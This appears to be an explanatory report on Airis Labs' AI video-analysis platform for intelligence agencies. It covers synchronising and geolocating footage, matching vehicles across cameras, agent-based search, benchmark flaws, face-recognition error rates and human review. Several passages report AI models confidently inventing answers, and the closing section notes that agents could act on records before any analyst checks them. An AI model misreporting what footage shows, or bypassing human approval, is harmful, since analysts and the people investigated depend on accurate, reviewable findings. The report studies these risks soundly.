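The investigators also need to know the order of events across the four recordings. The drone has the most accurate clock because it gets its time from GPS, and its footage shows the flash at 14:32:10. Light crosses a town in a few millionths of a second, so every camera that filmed the flash did so at practically the same moment. The street camera's clock showed 14:31:28 at the flash, so it was 42 seconds slow. The van that left the gate at 14:31:02 on that clock actually left at 14:31:44. Phone B filmed the flash 46.65 seconds into its video, so that recording began at 14:31:23.35.

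Phone A recorded only the bang. Software can line up two phones by sliding one soundtrack along the other until the loudest features match. This works well for people standing together, but sound travels at only about 343 meters per second in mild weather. A phone records a bang at:

time recorded = time of blast + distance ÷ 343

Phone A was 120 meters from the blast and recorded the bang 0.35 seconds after it. Phone B was 463 meters away and recorded it after 1.35 seconds. Their distances differ by 343 meters, so if the software treated the two bangs as simultaneous, the phones' videos would be one second out of sync. That error hardly matters for following a van, but it could matter a great deal for determining which of two people fired first.

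The correction depends on knowing where phone A was. The bang comes 19 seconds into its clip, and because the phone was 120 meters from the source, the software can put the start of the recording at 14:31:51.35. A system therefore has to estimate the time roughly, work out the locations, and then correct the timing.

Agencies can avoid some of this trouble with their own equipment. The patent *Audio watermark and synchronization tones for recording devices* describes cameras that emit tones carrying their identity and the time, and pick up the tones of other cameras nearby. Bystanders' phones don't do this. Silent footage without a visible flash requires visual methods. Naaman's *Synchronization of Multiple Videos* describes a method that aligns videos by using embeddings to match the key phases of an action. The method can also align separate performances of the same action, so a good match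 does not prove that two cameras filmed the same moment.

Airis has not explained how it synchronizes clips, though a platform built for such mixed footage presumably has some method.

### Working out where each camera stood

Geolocation is easy for three of the four recordings. The city knows where its street camera is. The next step is to convert an object's position in the picture into map coordinates, and Irisity, the maker of the analytics software IRIS+, holds a patent on doing this for fixed cameras. The drone's footage carries position data, but it is never exact. *Aerial Video Annotation*, a patent by Azulai, Barzelay and colleagues, therefore describes a way of placing labels on aerial video that takes the expected error into account.

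The delay between the flash and the bang in phone B's video can be used to check the GPS coordinates in its file. The delay is 1.35 seconds and sound travels at about 343 meters per second, so the phone was about 463 meters from the source. That matches the distance from the coordinates to the substation. Someone who had edited the coordinates would probably not have thought to change the soundtrack as well.

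Only phone A requires real detective work. Investigators who do this by hand go through a video frame by frame for landmarks and run dozens of screenshots through image search engines, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Software can shorten the work in two ways. The first is to search a map for a described arrangement of features. For example, a user can ask SPOT, a free tool from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, for a church within 100 meters of a building with ten or more stories, and it finds matching places in OpenStreetMap, according to DW Innovation's *Geolocation Tool SPOT*.

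The other way is to compare the picture with a large collection of images from known places. The American defense company AV advertises that its GeoPoint service draws on more than 250 million images and 9 billion map points and takes three to five minutes per image. GeoSpy, a tool sold mainly to police, worked from the picture alone, and so does its successor Raven, according to TechIntelPro's *Graylark Technologies Launches Raven Visual Intelligence Platform* (2026). GeoSpy's co-creator Dan Heinen told Silverman in an interview for *AI-enabled geolocation* (2025) that using a general language model for this job was like doing surgery with a chainsaw. Heinen sells the specialized alternative, but companies such as Airis do have to choose between general models and dedicated ones.

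Phone A's clip shows a church opposite an apartment tower. A map search finds two such places in the town, and the road markings fit only one, a junction 120 meters from the substation. A 15-meter error in that position would change the sound correction by up to about 0.04 seconds, which is negligible here.

Airis's own abilities in this area are unclear. A company profile on the job board of its investor TLV Partners says the platform has "high accuracy in locating urban areas", but gives no figure and doesn't specify whether that means finding the right city or the right street corner. The profile also wrongly gives the company's founding year as 2003, which makes its other claims less reliable.

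### Deciding whether it is the same van

The next step, entity resolution, may be the most valuable for an investigation. The footage shows a blue van at the gate, a blue van near each phone and a blue vehicle under the drone, and the system has to work out how many different vehicles there are.

Oracle names this step in Airis's design but doesn't describe the method. Recent research systems handle a simpler version of the problem. *VideoNPC* (2026) keeps a registry of the subjects that recur in a long video, so that later searches can refer to each one consistently, and *VMSA* (2026) keeps a searchable memory of entities and the events they take part in. Within one video, the camera, light and picture quality often stay similar, but Airis has to match a van across unrelated cameras, which is considerably harder.

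A standard statistical approach starts with the odds of a match before looking at any details and multiplies them by a factor for each clue. The factor is the probability of seeing the clue if the two vans are the same, divided by the probability of seeing it if they are different:

final odds = starting odds × factor for clue 1 × factor for clue 2

Suppose about 20 other vans of the same type and color could have been on the town's roads. The starting odds that phone A filmed the van from the gate are 1 to 20. Both vans have a roof rack and a dented rear door, a combination that is, say, 30 times as likely if they are the same van. Phone A's van also appears where it should be about ten seconds after the van left the gate, which multiplies the odds by 10. The final odds are 1/20 × 30 × 10, or 15 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

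Phone B's van has the same rack and dent. It appears 343 meters farther along the road than the van in phone A's clip and 28 seconds later, which implies a plausible speed of about 44 kilometers per hour. More vans could have reached that spot by then, so the timing contributes a factor of only 5. The odds that it is the same van are 7.5 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The drone films from above and cannot show the dent. The roof rack contributes a factor of 4 and the timing another 5, which gives even odds, a probability of 0.50.

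These factors are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them from many known matches and mismatches. Multiplying them also assumes that the clues are independent. If a local company owned a fleet of blue vans that all had the same rack, a system that treated color and rack as separate clues would overrate the match.

### The finished record

The software can now store its findings as linked records. The van becomes one entry with links to the event, the places and the clips, and each link carries its own source and confidence value. An analyst looking at the substation case might see this:

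| Finding | Corrected time | Place | Source and moment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 14:32:10 | Substation | Flash in three recordings, sound in both phones' videos | 0.99 |
| Blue van leaves | 14:31:44 | Substation gate | Street camera, 14:31:02 on its own clock | 0.97 |
| Plate ends in 473 | 14:31:44 | Substation gate | Street camera, same frames | 0.62 |
| Same van passes phone A | 14:31:54 | Church junction, 120 m from blast | Phone A, 0:03 | 0.94 |
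| Speaker says the van came from the substation | 14:31:57 | Church junction | Phone A, 0:06 | 0.81 |
| Same van passes phone B | 14:32:22 | Main road, 463 m from blast | Phone B, 0:59 | 0.88 |
| Possibly the same van | 14:33:05 | Road north of town | Drone, 14:33:05 | 0.50 |

"Machine-readable" means that another program can find every vehicle that left the gate in the five minutes before the explosion without processing any video. The Next Web reports that Airis's structured output is meant for both analysts and AI agents.

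The confidence values measure different things. The 0.94 is the probability that two sightings show the same van. The 0.81 refers to the accuracy of the transcript and would be the same if the speaker were lying. The 0.62 is the text recognition model's own score, which can be used as a probability only if the model is right about 62% of the time when it gives that score. Nothing in the table shows that the van was connected to the explosion.

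The fourth column lets a reviewer go back to the footage and catch at least some mistakes. The idea is older than current AI. *Video Synopsis and Indexing*, by Pritch, Rav-Acha and Peleg, describes a way to condense surveillance video by showing activities from different times together, in a summary that also serves as an index to the original recording. The Twelve Labs speaker said business customers often need to return to the moment in the source video that an answer came from. Oracle calls Airis's output "evidence-linked", which suggests that it links back to the footage, but Oracle does not say whether the links lead to an exact frame or only to a file.

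### Agents that search and check

An analyst rarely finds everything with one query, and agents can do much of the repeated searching. The research systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly follow the same pattern. *SAVE* (2026) describes Deep Video Discovery, a 2025 system that gives a language model tools for summarizing the whole video, finding clips and inspecting frames within a chosen interval. The model can use them in any order until it is ready to answer. In *Finding the Right Evidence* (2026), the clip search compares embeddings of the query and of written captions by cosine similarity and returns the best matches with their times. The agent can then inspect up to 50 of the original frames for details missing from the captions, such as the number of people or the color of an object.

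That last step is important because every caption leaves out some details. If the captioning model wrote "a van drives away" and left out the dent, no search of the captions will find the dent. For this reason, *VMSA* and *VideoNPC* both let the agent return to the source video.

*Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (Jäckl, Vopálková et al., 2026) applies the approach to large collections of video, which is closer to what Airis's customers need. The Video Browser Showdown is a competition in which experts search such collections under time limits. In the paper's system, a planner agent reads the task and everything found so far, then chooses the next query, filter or inspection. A browser agent labels each returned frame as irrelevant, relevant or a match, and watches the surrounding scene if the frame looks promising. An inspector agent answers questions about particular frames or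 videos. All three write to a shared memory, which helps the planner avoid repeating failed searches.

In tests that asked the agents to find one scene from a written description, each of three runs found nine of 11 scenes. The agents were often faster than the best human experts, but they also submitted many more wrong answers. In 46% of the successful runs, the first query ranked the right scene outside the top 100, so much of the agents' success came from refining the search. The researchers gave them clear and complete descriptions, and an investigator who only partly knows what to look for would probably get worse results from the same system.

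For the substation, a planner might look up the time of the explosion, search for vehicles at the gate in the preceding five minutes, and then follow the van's links to the other sightings. Because the drone sighting has a confidence of only 0.50, the planner would have an inspector recheck those frames before a reporting agent wrote anything.

Airis's planning, retrieval and reporting agents fit this pattern closely. Academic groups have built working systems along the same lines, which makes Oracle's description believable but also means the published architecture is not unusual. Any technical lead would have to come from what Airis has kept private, such as how well it matches vehicles and people across cameras.

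### Why the software runs inside the customer's cloud

Many online AI services require customers to send their data to the provider's servers. For an intelligence agency, that would expose its searches as well as its footage, and a search for a particular face or address reveals whom the agency is interested in. Transcripts or embeddings made from classified video can also be as sensitive as the video itself. Oracle notes that agencies often cannot move video, metadata or the resulting intelligence into ordinary commercial services, so they need software that runs where the data is already stored.

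Oracle offers separate cloud regions for this purpose. The US Defense Department rates cloud services by "impact level", with levels 4 and 5 for sensitive but unclassified information and level 6 for information classified up to Secret. Oracle's government cloud is approved for level 4 and its defense cloud for level 5, and only US citizens manage them. Its National Security Regions are approved for level 6 and have no connection to the internet. Oracle also sells disconnected regions to other governments and runs a British cloud with security-cleared British staff.

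These approvals apply to Oracle's infrastructure, and software that runs on it usually needs its own approval. In its infrastructure ad, Airis Labs sought someone to manage its progress toward FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, and toward an "authority to operate", an agency's formal permission to use a system. Airis was therefore still pursuing at least some approvals in the spring of 2026. It doesn't depend on Oracle, since according to the ad the platform already runs on air-gapped networks and in sovereign clouds, with Google's cloud and customers' own servers as further options.

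Without the internet, the software cannot call a commercial model, so Airis has to install every model on site and deliver each update separately. Jäckl and colleagues showed that running models locally is practical for video search. All their agents used one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a single Nvidia H100 processor, with no outside service. But Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so some defense customers would probably insist on a different model.

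Geolocation is harder at an air-gapped site, because a tool that compares pictures with hundreds of millions of reference images needs a local copy of them that someone keeps up to date. Staff also have to transfer public clips into the site before the software can compare them with classified footage. Computing power is limited to the processors that the site's owner has installed, although the launch announcement in Globes promised that Airis's agents "scale infinitely across missions".

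## What speed claims, field use and published tests show about accuracy

Software of this kind fills in its records even when its findings are wrong. Airis has made two public claims about how well its product works. According to SiliconANGLE, the company says the platform can make some video analysis tasks 150 times faster. In its launch announcement in Globes, Airis calls the product "validated by the analysts who rely on it, not by benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed test with known answers for comparing systems, so Airis is also giving a reason for publishing no scores.

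### What "150 times faster" can mean

SiliconANGLE doesn't give a task, baseline or error rate, and neither does the other launch coverage. Oracle comes closest, saying that extracting details from a clip by hand "could take hours or days", but it doesn't give a comparable time for Airis. At 150 times the speed, ten hours of work would take four minutes.

The 150-fold speedup is easy to believe for search alone. At that rate, footage that takes a person an hour to watch would take 24 seconds. A server can compare a query with the embeddings of a thousand hours of footage in less than a second, so 150 is, if anything, low for this task.

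But the server can do that only after other models have processed the footage. Suppose processing takes 20 minutes for each hour of video. The first search then takes 20 minutes and 24 seconds, about three times faster than watching. If analysts run 100 searches that would each have required watching the hour again, the software takes one hour in total, compared with 100 hours of watching. The same program is therefore 3, 100 or 150 times faster, depending on whether processing time is included and how many searches are run.

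The speed advantage depends just as much on the baseline. If an investigator skims at eight times normal speed, a 150-fold advantage falls to about 19-fold. A company can also shorten the wait by adding computers. A single urban incident can produce thousands of hours of footage, according to The Next Web. Fifty servers that each process video at three times playback speed would get through it 150 times faster than one person watching at normal speed. That is useful in an emergency, but the customer has to pay for all 50 servers.

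Customers care most about how much faster the whole job gets. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the relevant argument about computers in 1967, and it applies equally well to an office:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original work that the software speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If a tenth of the work is human checking that takes as long as before, *p* is 0.9 and the whole job runs about 9.4 times faster, which is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.006).

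| Share of the original work that doesn't speed up | Speedup of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2 |
| 10% | 9.4 |
| 25% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

If people still do a tenth of the work, the job can get at most ten times faster, however fast the software is. Beyond a certain point, then, a customer gains more from software that gives people fewer results to check than from software that searches faster.

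A similarly modest estimate comes from Project Maven, the US military's best-known program for analyzing imagery with AI. One user told Katrina Manson, for Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), that Maven made it possible to approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is up to 2.7 times as fast for a complete task that includes a person, but it doesn't show how many of the approvals were right.

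Speed and accuracy also trade off. A program that analyzes one frame in a hundred will finish sooner than one that analyzes every frame, but it will miss more brief events. A buyer needs an error rate to tell whether a fast system is efficient or is missing too much.

### A million clips, of which 100 matter

A buyer mainly needs to know the system's recall (the share of relevant items it finds) and precision (the share of its results that are relevant). The announcement in Globes contains a promise to help ensure that "critical signals are never missed", which taken literally means 100% recall, but no promise about precision.

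Suppose an agency holds a million clips and 100 of them matter. Its software finds 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 ÷ 10,094, or about 0.9%, so only about one alert in 106 is real. Irrelevant clips are so numerous that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the relevant ones. A salesperson could still truthfully call this software 99% accurate, because it sorts 989,996 of the million clips correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate by the same measure. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one irrelevant clip in 10,500.

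Precision improves if investigators already know roughly where and when to look. If they narrow the archive to 1,000 clips that include all 100 relevant ones, software with the same error rates finds 95 of those and wrongly flags nine others, so its precision is 91%. The same models could therefore work very well for users of Airis's investigation tool but give the people watching its live feed too many false alarms to handle.

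Ranking the results helps because analysts can start with the highest-scoring clips and stop when further clips are no longer useful. How much it helps depends on whether the relevant clips get the highest scores, and only a test on footage with known answers can show that.

### Validation by analysts

Friedman's interview with CTech and the launch announcement together suggest an argument for trusting field use over test scores. Real footage is harder than test footage, so coping with it is stronger evidence that a product works. Users see failures immediately, so developers can fix them, and analysts with urgent work keep using only what helps them.

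The premise about harder footage has good support. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models that process images and text, mostly on footage from fixed cameras above roads and in warehouses, including scenes at night and in rain. The models scored roughly 9 to 24 points below their published results on consumer video and ordinary photos when they had to check whether a stated event had happened, find the object that a phrase describes, or work out when an event starts and ends. On general questions about a video, their scores stayed within 5.3 points of the published results. The researchers work at Clemson University and at NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in this market and entered its own models in the test.

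iHLS says Airis can work with incomplete and noisy footage, but it reports no results showing how well.

Users notice false alerts, which waste their time, but they don't see the clips that the software failed to flag, so the claim that they see failures immediately is only half right. In the example above, five relevant clips are among the 989,906 that nobody opens, and an analyst checking those at random would have to look at about 198,000 to expect to find one. If users complain only about false alerts, developers will be tempted to make the software flag less, and users will then report an improvement even as recall falls.

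Much field footage also lacks a "ground truth", a reliable record of what happened. If the software places a camera at a certain junction, a patrol can go there and check, but nobody may ever confirm the identity of a masked man in a blurred clip. If an analyst's agreement counts as confirmation, any mistake that the analyst and the software both make will look like a success.

Continued use is evidence that a product is worth having, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because use also depends on the alternatives. Some European investigators had little besides a fast-forward button, and a product could be far better than that and still miss a third of what matters. Agencies also choose the software for their analysts, who may have to use whatever is installed. In the first days after October 7, the people using Airis had no time to compare it with a rival system and probably didn't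 have one.

An agency could measure recall in the field without a public benchmark by hiding 200 clips it knows to be relevant in the incoming footage and counting how many the software finds. If the software finds 190, recall on those clips is 95%, give or take about three points. Airport security agencies test X-ray screeners in much the same way, by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. Two teams could also search the same archive independently. If one finds 80 relevant clips, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, the archive probably holds about 100 relevant clips (80 × 60 ÷ 48). The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same dark or shaky clips.

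Airis's customers may have run tests like these in private, and secrecy would keep both good and bad results out of the press. The Next Web still found the company's position slightly worrying when it comes to disclosure to buyers. "Validated by analysts" could mean a careful trial or informal praise.

### The case against benchmarks

Airis has good reasons to distrust public tests. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks in *Video-Index* by withholding most of the evidence from models. They gave some models only the answer options and others the question as well. In further tests, they supplied answers to other questions, a single frame, written captions, a short stretch of the video or its frames in scrambled order. A benchmark "broke" when a model with this limited information scored within five points of one given the normal video input.

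Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 broke when models were given no frames, and only 38 withstood every attack. Across 51 benchmarks, models that saw the frames in scrambled order kept a median of 96% of their normal score, although the order of events is much of what distinguishes a video from a set of photos. The share of benchmarks that broke without visual input rose from 19% for releases through 2024 to 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues point to the use of language models to write questions, which can leave the answer recoverable from the text.

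Some published tests also suffer from leaked data. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined five benchmarks for photo geolocation. In four of them, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data, so a program could recognize the photographer's camera and habits and copy the location of a neighboring picture. One leading system, GeoRanker, placed 32.7% of the photos in a Flickr test within a kilometer of their true location when it could use the original database, which contained some of the test photos. The share fell to 25.1% when those copies were removed and the database was made smaller, and to 12.1% with a database of that same smaller size that excluded the test photographers' other pictures.

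Test footage is often too clean as well. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) used view counts to filter out poor material. Its 800 videos, almost all shorter than 20 minutes, have a median of 355,000 views. Investigators may need shaky recordings of dark streets, which rarely get that many views.

Most benchmarks also test one step at a time, but an investigation depends on several in sequence. For example, software may have to detect a vehicle, correct the video's timestamp, work out where the camera was and match the vehicle to another sighting. If each step works 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four will work only about 66% of the time. A product can also be more accurate than its individual steps, because one recording can reveal a mistake in another. Scores for individual steps don't show which effect is larger.

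These faults are reasons to design better tests. Researchers found them through controlled comparisons, and user satisfaction would not have revealed that GeoRanker was recognizing photographers. An agency could avoid most of the problems by testing products on its own closed cases, using footage that no vendor has seen.

### Long recordings and the timing of events

The best recent tests show fast progress in answering questions about video. Song and colleagues started with 505,518 questions and kept 840 that could not be answered with the shortcuts they tried, after Claude Opus 5 checked the answers against the frames. Some models could work as agents, using tools to jump through a video, crop frames and enlarge details.

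| Who answered | Correct answers on Video-Index |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6% |
| Human volunteers | 55.0% |
| Best open model tested, Molmo2-8B, without tools | 19.0% |

On questions that Claude Opus 5 answered both with and without tools, tools raised its score by 19.8 points. That is encouraging for products built around agents, such as Airis's. The low score for open models is less encouraging, since a downloadable model is the obvious choice for sites without internet access. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the open models were small and the researchers had used one of them to filter out easy questions, which made low scores more likely for that kind of model.

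*Video-MME-v2* grades models more strictly than by the percentage of correct answers, so its low model scores may not contradict these results. Its best model in April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4, and human experts scored 90.7. Questions come in groups of four, and in the groups that test consistency, a model with *N* right answers earns (*N* ÷ 4)², so three right answers earn 0.56 rather than 0.75. A model that answered two-thirds of these questions correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would score 50. Google has also released newer models since. The test also showed a weakness that matters for silent street cameras. Letting a model reason at length helped when the video had subtitles but sometimes hurt when it had only pictures.

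Video length is becoming less of an obstacle. *VideoAtlas* (2026) extended existing tests to ten hours per video and used an agent that navigates through the recording instead of reading it from start to finish. With a Gemini model, the agent's score fell by only 1.9 points to 70.1% on one test, and by 7.1 points to 69.1% on another. With a Qwen model, its score fell by 0.7 points on one of the tests, compared with 13.2 points for a system that took evenly spaced frames and 28.2 for one that relied on written captions. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product searches the footage itself or only stored descriptions of it.

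Models are much worse at finding when something happened. The usual score divides the overlap between the model's answer and the true event by the total time the two cover. If an event lasts from second 60 to second 90 and the model answers 70 to 100, they share 20 seconds out of 40, for a score of 50%. In the tests by Bhat and colleagues, no model averaged more than 55.7%. *HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026) tested ten current models on videos of surgery, and on timing questions they averaged 26.9% for short segments and 12.6% for whole procedures. Surgical video looks very different from street footage, but it is similarly long and unedited.

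More relevant training data may not fix this. Bhat and colleagues found that models with more training on physical environments gained 14 to 26 points in tracking and locating objects but almost nothing on the two timing tasks. They attribute this to a shortage of training video with detailed timestamps. Friedman's point about learning from operational footage could therefore be right for vehicles and weapons, even if such footage does little to improve timing. A system that must establish that a van was at a gate at 14:31:44 should get that time from a tracker and a corrected clock, because a general model's answer could easily be ten seconds off.

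### Finding one clip in a large collection

The search agents built by Jäckl and colleagues found nine of 11 scenes. With so few tasks, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 95%.

Tests of this kind also assume that the clip exists. An investigator often doesn't know whether anyone filmed the van. If no one did, a search engine will still return a best match, and its score may not be much lower than that of a correct one. To be useful in an investigation, the software has to detect when there is no match, and a benchmark in which every question has an answer doesn't test that.

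### Placing a photo on the map

With the leaked photographers excluded, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model, did best in Jiang and colleagues' Flickr test, placing 24.3% of the photos within a kilometer. GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%, and both beat GeoRanker and the other specialized systems. Neither Gemini nor GPT used the reference database, although Google and OpenAI may have trained their models on some of the same public photos.

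The finding complicates the advice of GeoSpy's co-creator against using general models for this job. But the specialized systems in this test came from academic researchers, and a company with more, and more recent, reference images might do better. Recognizing the photographer can also be a legitimate way to locate a clip. If police have 50 clips from one phone and can place 49 of them, the last was probably filmed nearby. That is a useful lead, as long as the software doesn't present it as something visible in the picture.

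An older test, *Where on Earth?* (2025), used 810 images. Models had to choose the country from several options for 500 of them and name the street for the other 310. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56.3%, and the best open model averaged 34.7%. These averages combine an easy task with a hard one, so they don't show how often a model finds the right street.

Newer models can also be less accurate than older ones. In 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat gave 24 AI models 20 of its members' holiday photos and graded each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* republished the results. Google's AI Mode did best, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than an older OpenAI model. In a photo of a city street, the older model identified the street, while GPT-5 chose the wrong country. The sample was small and these models are now out of date, but an agency that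 has tested a product still needs to test it again whenever the vendor replaces a model inside it.

Vendors publish higher numbers. AV's *GeoPoint* data sheet advertises "up to 80%" accuracy within 500 meters. It also lists more than 98% accuracy for the country, more than 70% for the city and more than 50% at street level. A photo placed within 500 meters of its true position will usually be in the right city too, so the 80% figure must describe a favorable case. AV says accuracy varies by query, but it doesn't describe the test images or how it chose them.

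According to the data sheet, AV has more than 1,000 reference images per square kilometer in cities but only about 10 to 20 in remote areas. Such a service will probably perform below its headline figure for a customer who works mostly on rural borders.

### Matching people and faces

Software that matches people across cameras compares clothing, build and sometimes gait, because faces are often too small to use. A standard academic test, Market-1501, dates from 2015 and uses footage from six cameras outside a supermarket at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By about 2020, the best methods ranked a correct match first in more than 95% of searches. That older result came from favorable conditions, because people wore the same clothes from one camera to the next and the person being searched for was always in the collection. In real searches, a suspect may take off a jacket or leave the area.

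Following one object within a single camera's view is easier. In the newer tests by Bhat and colleagues, which used simulated warehouse scenes, specialized trackers scored about 80 out of 100. The leading general models came within about five points of them over short periods but fell further behind over longer ones. For a company like Airis, which combines several models, this favors using a specialized tracker for the task.

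Face recognition has the best public testing of any component because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has for years compared companies' algorithms on images they haven't seen. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed in only 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, compared with 4% in 2014. Those were mainly posed, well-lit police photos. In NIST's 2017 test on video, the best algorithm identified 94.4% of passengers at an airport boarding gate, according to William Crumpler's 2020 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. At a sports venue, however, leading algorithms identified only 36% to 87% of people, depending on where the camera was.

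Face recognition has improved considerably since then, so these error rates are out of date. But the causes of the gap between posed photos and video remain. People in the field look down, move, wear hats and masks, and appear as a few dozen pixels. A vendor that quotes a NIST score should say which test it comes from.

False matches also increase with the number of comparisons. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If an agency searches for one unknown face among a million people on file, it should expect one false match on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. If it searches the same file for 1,000 unknown faces from a day of street video, it should expect about 1,000 false matches. In 2019 NIST found that, with many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others.

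### Snow, darkness and missing detail

Accuracy in military image analysis can fall sharply when conditions change. Manson reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right closer to 60% of the time, and below 30% in snow. AI models for images have advanced enormously in the more than two years since, so Maven's accuracy in clear weather is probably much higher now. The drop by half in snow is still relevant, because a single average can hide a condition in which the system is nearly useless.

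Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program had seemed about 90% accurate, but was right perhaps 25% of the time when it had to find missiles from a different camera angle. The general who described the test said the program remained confident in its wrong answers. A confidence value that is reliable for one kind of footage can therefore be misleading for another, which matters for Airis because it takes in many kinds.

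Low light and compression both degrade footage. In the dark, a camera has to brighten a weak signal, which adds noise, or keep its shutter open longer, which blurs movement. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and messaging services usually compress uploaded clips again. A license plate that is legible after the first compression may not be after the second. Song and colleagues gave a model sharper frames in one trial and more frequent frames in another. Sharper frames helped more on 11 benchmarks and more frequent frames on three, but most benchmarks showed little difference. Sharper frames helped with small details, and more frequent ones helped with brief events. Software cannot recover a detail that no frame contains, and a program that "enhances" such an image fills the gap with something plausible.

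General models can fill gaps in much the same way when they answer in words. In the Bellingcat test, most of the 24 models invented a location at some point, and even the best were sometimes confidently wrong. The text-only comparisons suggest that models sometimes guess from the wording of the question. In *HeiCo-FOCUS*, models averaged 41.7% on short segments with the video and 30.4% from the text alone, so they could earn much of their score without the video. In an investigation, an analyst who asks "What weapon is the man holding?" may get the name of a weapon when the man is holding an umbrella. A simple check is to ask the same question about footage that cannot contain the answer and see whether the software reports that it can't answer.

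### Recycled and AI-generated clips

All of these tests assume that the footage is genuine, but public clips are often mislabeled. Scenes from *Arma 3*, a realistic military video game, have circulated as footage of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and its maker, Bohemia Interactive, published advice in 2022 on how to recognize them. More commonly, someone reposts a real video from another year or country. An object detector can correctly find a tank in such a clip, but a high score for detecting tanks doesn't protect against a wrong date or place.

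A common index could help here. Hashes catch only exact copies, but embeddings stay similar when someone crops or recompresses a clip. If the archive already holds the same scene from 2019, the software can show both versions to an analyst. The check will be weakest for footage from places the agency has never studied, because the archive is least likely to hold an older copy.

AI-generated video has no older copy to find, so the better defense is to compare it with independent recordings. In the substation case, a fake clip of the explosion would have to match the flash in the street camera's footage, the delay of the sound in the phone videos, and the weather and traffic in all of them. A single fake will often get at least one of these details wrong. But someone can now generate several clips of the same invented event from different angles and post them from different accounts. Software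 that counts each new angle as independent evidence would rate the event as more likely to be real with every fake. It should give more weight to recordings an agency obtained directly than to agreement among anonymous posts.

The base-rate problem also applies to automatic detectors of generated video. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine clips. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine clips, so about 85% of the clips it flags will be genuine. An agency that automatically deleted every flagged clip would delete far more genuine evidence than disinformation. The ten fakes the detector missed would also seem more trustworthy because they had passed a test.

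## Human review and legal authority

An agency using Airis needs people to catch the software's errors and legal permission to search the footage. Oracle's post about Airis covers both briefly, describing a "human-in-the-loop" workflow in which analysts can "quickly validate each inference" and saying the platform works on "authorized" video, images, sound, text and metadata. In practice, the customer has to supply both safeguards. Airis can include an approval step in the software, but the agency provides the reviewers, their training and their time. Oracle leaves permission to search the footage to "each agency's legal authorities and policies", which differ greatly between an army, a police force and a border agency.

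### What a reviewer can catch

"Human-in-the-loop" can describe several arrangements that fail in different ways. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) defines them precisely using ideas from the theory of computation. In practice, an agency that analyzes video chooses whether a person approves each inference, approves only the final report, or audits a sample later.

If a person approves each inference, an analyst on the substation case would confirm that the plate ends in 473, that the speaker mentioned the substation, and that the van near phone A is the one from the gate. This review catches mistakes that can be seen or heard in a single clip, such as an umbrella labeled as a weapon, but it is worse at catching mistakes that involve several clips. A reviewer could approve three sightings of a blue van one at a time without noticing that the van would have had to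 travel at 200 kilometers per hour to make all three.

Someone who approves the final report sees the whole account and can notice that contradiction, or a conclusion that goes further than the evidence. But a sentence such as "the van passed the church at 14:31:54" leaves out the dented door and the 0.94 probability it is based on. The reviewer has to open the footage to check them, and well-written text makes that seem unnecessary. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a 2026 research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

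An audit means checking a random sample of records after the agency has used them. It can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as a much higher error rate for license plates read at night. If 5% of the records are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten bad ones, enough to estimate that the true rate is between roughly 2% and 8%. The result comes too late to help a driver whom police have already stopped by mistake, but the agency can use it to identify which model or setting to fix.

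All of these reviews start from what the software produced, so none of them shows what it failed to retrieve. In the earlier example, reviewers would not see the five relevant clips that the software missed. Psychologists call a failure to act because the system gave no alert an "omission error". Following a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence is a "commission error", as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains. Having a person approve alerts can prevent only commission errors. To find omissions, an agency needs to plant test clips or run a second, independent search.

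Oracle describes approval of each inference but doesn't say whether the software stops an unapproved inference from being passed on. Airis designed its structured output for AI agents as well as analysts, so without such a block, an agent could use a record to plan its next search or write part of a report before anyone had looked at the footage.

### 84 hours of alerts

The software in the earlier example produced 10,094 alerts. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 84 hours, which is more than two 40-hour weeks for one analyst or one long day for a team of ten. Spending five seconds on each would cut the total to 14 hours but leave barely enough time to play a clip.

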